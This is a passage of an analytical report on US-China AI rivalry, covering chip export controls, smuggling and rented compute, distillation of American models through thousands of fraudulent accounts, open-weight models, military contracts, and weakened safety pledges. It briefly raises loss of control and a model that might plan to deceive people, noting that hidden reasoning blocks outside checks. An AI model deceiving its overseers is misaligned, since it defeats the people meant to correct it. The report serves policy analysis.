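In this example, China would gain most from protecting people who report problems. If warnings got through 80% of the time, its chance of stopping the system would rise to 36%. The United States would gain most from giving someone the power and duty to stop a dangerous project. If that step worked 80% of the time, its chance would rise to 45%.

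The evidence doesn't clearly favour either country. American companies have done better on misuse and publish more about loss of control, while the Chinese government, once it recognises a danger, has more power to stop a company. For now, the United States has the most capable models and the most compute to run them, so a serious loss of control is more likely to begin there. A longer American lead would give the United States more time for safety work, but American companies would also meet each new danger first.

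## How rivalry has changed the way frontier AI is built

AI developers face pressure from rivalry between states and from rivalry between companies, and the rivalry between companies would continue even if China had no AI industry. Politicians and executives often cite China to defend their decisions, so it helps to ask whether they would have made the same decisions without a foreign rival.

### American chip controls since 2022

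Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or other technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls. Its first broad controls on AI chips took effect in October 2022, and for a while Nvidia responded to each new rule by designing a chip that fell just within its limits.

| Date | What changed | What followed |
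| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Limits on the most powerful AI chips and on the machines and expertise needed to make advanced chips | Nvidia sold China the H800, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to the H800 | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more chipmaking machines | A shortage of this memory held back Chinese chipmakers |
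| January to May 2025 | The Biden administration issued a licensing system for most of the world, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it | Nobody was sure which parts still applied |
| April to July 2025 | Washington stopped H20 sales, then allowed them again | Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip |
| January 2026 | BIS began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Beijing let in only a limited number |
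| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chinese developers expected delays |

The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, so allowing its sale was the largest relaxation so far. President Trump announced it after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for it for months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Washington approved ten Chinese customers and charged a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

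Beijing then kept most of the chips out. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why.

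The chips in Hong Kong have about twice as much computing power as Epoch AI's low estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. American rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, so it was Beijing that kept Chinese developers from using the chips. It wanted to make the country less dependent on American technology, even though those developers were short of compute.

### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

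Smugglers usually buy chips or servers through a company in a permitted country and send them on to China. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Another investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may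 have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, so concern for good trade relations may have weakened enforcement.

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and, for a long time, mostly legal, because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A data centre operator in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips, and a developer in Beijing could train models on them over the internet. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way.

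The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It came from outside the agency that normally writes such rules: BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
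- Sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance. For each chip, this is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832. The limit is 12 million, or about 758 such chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

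The limit would still allow a useful amount of research. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model it released in December 2024, and 750 H100s could supply that in about five months. But frontier developers now use far more compute, so the limit would make it very hard to train a competitive flagship model in one rented data centre.

A Chinese company might instead rent smaller amounts of compute in several places, since the limit applies only to a single data centre or to several that work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers. Chips spread across sites are poorly suited to one large training run but good enough for small experiments or for serving users. The rule also repeals the Biden administration's unenforced control on exporting model weights.

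The first effects appeared within a week, when The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

### Distillation and the American response

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a developer benefit from an American company's compute without renting any chips. Answers that include the other model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how to work through a problem. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which American companies forbid in their terms of service.

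In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that the methods for using US models to train Chinese ones were becoming more sophisticated as chip controls tightened.

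Distillation can't replace most of a model's training, so a developer still needs plenty of chips. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, they would total 80 billion tokens. That is about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3. The copied answers matter more in later training, which teaches a model to reason and write code.

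The US government has mostly responded with warnings. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American models on an industrial scale since late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that Washington was applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't justify using thousands of fake accounts. It is less clear whether American law forbids the copying itself, since Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that it does.

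Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Washington had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. That month Washington ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI, a step that Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) called discriminatory. The order reduces the agencies' exposure to Chinese products but does nothing to stop copying.

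American companies have done more to prevent distillation. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which some had done to extract the model's reasoning, and separated its models more strictly from one another. These defences seem to be working, as one of The Business Times' sources partly blamed them for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But when OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly began to distil Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If a company blocks distillation on its own, copiers may therefore just switch to a competitor's models.

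### Do the controls hold China back?

Chinese developers say that American chip controls hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese executives may exaggerate the shortage to excuse weak results or to persuade Beijing to allow more imports. But the delays at Z.ai and the longer gap that Moonshot expects between its models also suggest that the shortage is slowing development.

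Chinese models, however, are closer to American ones than the gap in compute would suggest. The compute used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so America's sevenfold advantage equals about 17 months of growth, but Chinese models trail by only three to nine months. This comparison is rough, because a country's total compute is not the amount it uses for any one model. Still, distillation, skilled researchers and efficient methods have probably made up for much of China's shortage of compute.

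Some critics argue that the controls backfire by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient. Z.ai, for example, says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. DeepSeek's V3, the best-known example, is weak evidence that the controls failed, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s. Those chips were nearly as good as the banned ones, and Nvidia sold them legally until October 2023.

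Anthropic replies that better methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. If a Chinese laboratory finds a way to train a model with half the compute, an American laboratory with seven times as many chips can use the same method and keep its sevenfold advantage. This is easy because Chinese developers often publish their methods. More compute also lets the American laboratory run more experiments and find its own improvements.

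That is a good reply if the question is who leads. But some dangers depend on what a model can do, however good its rivals are. If a Chinese model becomes able to break into power grids, a better American model may help defenders, but it doesn't remove the threat. More efficient methods make it possible to build such a model sooner.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by several months, and would have slowed them more without smuggling and rented chips. If the November rule works, China's lag should grow during 2027. If Moonshot and Z.ai stay within a few months of the frontier despite losing most of their rented compute, that would be strong evidence that the controls matter less than Anthropic thinks.

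### Open models as a response to the controls

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. Open models, which developers can run and change themselves, become more valuable when developers fear losing access to foreign chips and services.

For the main test, the researchers counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a personal copy of a project that a programmer makes to build on it. They counted forks in the weeks around four American policy decisions: an August 2022 law subsidising American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and activity linked to China with activity linked to the United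 States.

After these decisions, Chinese activity rose by 0.143 forks a week per language-model project, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. American activity rose by only 0.012, or about one for every 83. The difference was largest around the decisions that directly limited access to chips.

The study's weak point is how it tells the two countries apart. GitHub's public records don't show where a programmer is, so Jin and colleagues assigned all activity before 18:00 to China and all later activity to the United States. GitHub records times in universal time, so the "Chinese" hours would include the whole working day in India, most of it in Europe, and the morning in New York. Any worldwide rise in interest would therefore appear mainly as a Chinese one. However, a rise spread evenly over the day would give a Chinese-to-American ratio of three to one, and the study found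 about twelve to one. The division of hours probably doesn't fully explain the result, but the programmers responsible were not all in China.

A second test compared the numbers of Chinese and American research papers on doing more with less compute, for example by shrinking models or running them on phones. After October 2022, the Chinese count rose relative to the American one. This fits the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but the study did not measure these papers as a share of each country's research. China was publishing more AI research of all kinds, which would have produced some of the same increase.

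The study gives better evidence of how far Chinese open models have spread. Researchers in both countries mention them at similar rates, and company researchers in the United States use them too. American patents often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama but almost never Chinese open models. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and worries about regulation keep Chinese models out of patents, and that patents therefore understate their use in American business. Their tests also show that outside developers improve open models after release. Among small models, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals.

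Jin and colleagues link American policy to Chinese openness but do not claim to have proved that one caused the other. Chinese companies had other reasons to publish their weights. Open release wins users who would not send their data to a server in China, and it helps a company that is behind attract developers. Meta released Llama's weights for similar reasons, though no government was limiting its chips. Some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private even as the controls have tightened. American policy probably strengthened the open-weight strategy but is unlikely to have created it.

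The controls did more for China's chipmakers. Anthropic points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips, including through a programme launched in 2015. But Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could buy them freely, and now they have to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. James says domestic chips have cornered the Chinese market. These sales give Huawei money and experience, although it can still make only a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia does.

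### Military contracts

American AI companies used to be wary of military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone video after thousands of employees protested, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies that November. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

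In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Two of its executives justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. When OpenAI began working with the weapons maker Anduril in December 2024, the companies also cited the race with China.

Rivalry with China is one cause of the government's demand for military AI, since American defence planning has treated China as the main rival since 2018. It explains less about why the companies changed their minds. They were short of money for compute, wanted influence in Washington and saw competitors signing similar deals. OpenAI was responding to an American competitor's refusal when it reached its agreement with the Pentagon, within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic. The models have also reportedly been used in combat in Iran and Venezuela,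 in wars that had little to do with Chinese AI.

### Regulation and secrecy

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order opposing state AI laws and directing the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. The order said that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that companies had to be free to innovate without cumbersome rules. Competition with China was mostly a justification for the order. Chinese developers must pass security assessments and register their models before launch, which is more than any American state requires, yet they have stayed close to the frontier. Companies also had reasons unrelated to China to oppose the state laws, such as the cost of following different rules in different states.

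AI companies first became secretive mainly to keep ideas from business rivals. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no Chinese company was close to matching it. OpenAI still withheld the model's size, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. In September 2024 it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Distillation has since given American companies a stronger reason to keep secrets from China in particular. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, even those outside China, which cost it revenue. Hiding a model's reasoning also harms safety, because outside researchers can't use it to check whether the model is planning to deceive people. A developer can limit this harm by giving trusted evaluators access that customers don't have, as Amodei proposes.

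### Weaker safety commitments

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic made an unusual promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The pause would last until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what anyone else did.

Anthropic removed that promise in a new version of the policy, published in February 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to have outsiders review some of those reports. The change came on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, which concerned military use rather than the training covered by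 the promise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors advanced quickly. The company also said that governments had begun to put competitiveness before safety.

The most important competitors were probably American. If China's AI industry had vanished in February 2026, Anthropic would still have faced OpenAI and Google, whose models were about as good as its own. Without those two companies, Anthropic would have led China by several months and could have paused for part of that time. China may have contributed indirectly, because fear of losing to it made Washington less willing to pass rules binding every American company. Such rules would have made a unilateral promise less necessary.

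The change was more honest than keeping a promise the company no longer expected to honour. But it also removed a commitment that would have been most useful in a close race, when a company has the most to lose by pausing. In September Amodei called for companies to slow down together, which fits the new policy better than the old one.

OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its policy so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The clause covers releases by Chinese and American developers alike. If several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

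### When rivalry slowed development

Rivalry between the two governments has also slowed AI development, mainly in China. The American controls were designed to do this, and Beijing's pursuit of self-reliance has had the same effect. In 2025 the Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported that the attempt failed despite help from Huawei's engineers, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and released the model late. The H200s left in Hong Kong are a larger example of the same policy.

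None of these delays came from concern about safety. A developer short of chips may even cut safety testing first. Some participants at China's main AI conference said this had happened in China.

Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview was closer to deliberate caution. The company expected others, both American and Chinese, to build models with similar hacking skills before long, and it wanted the makers of important software to fix their flaws first. Rivalry between states was therefore only part of the reason. The limited release also protected Anthropic's business, since outsiders can't easily distil a model they can't use.
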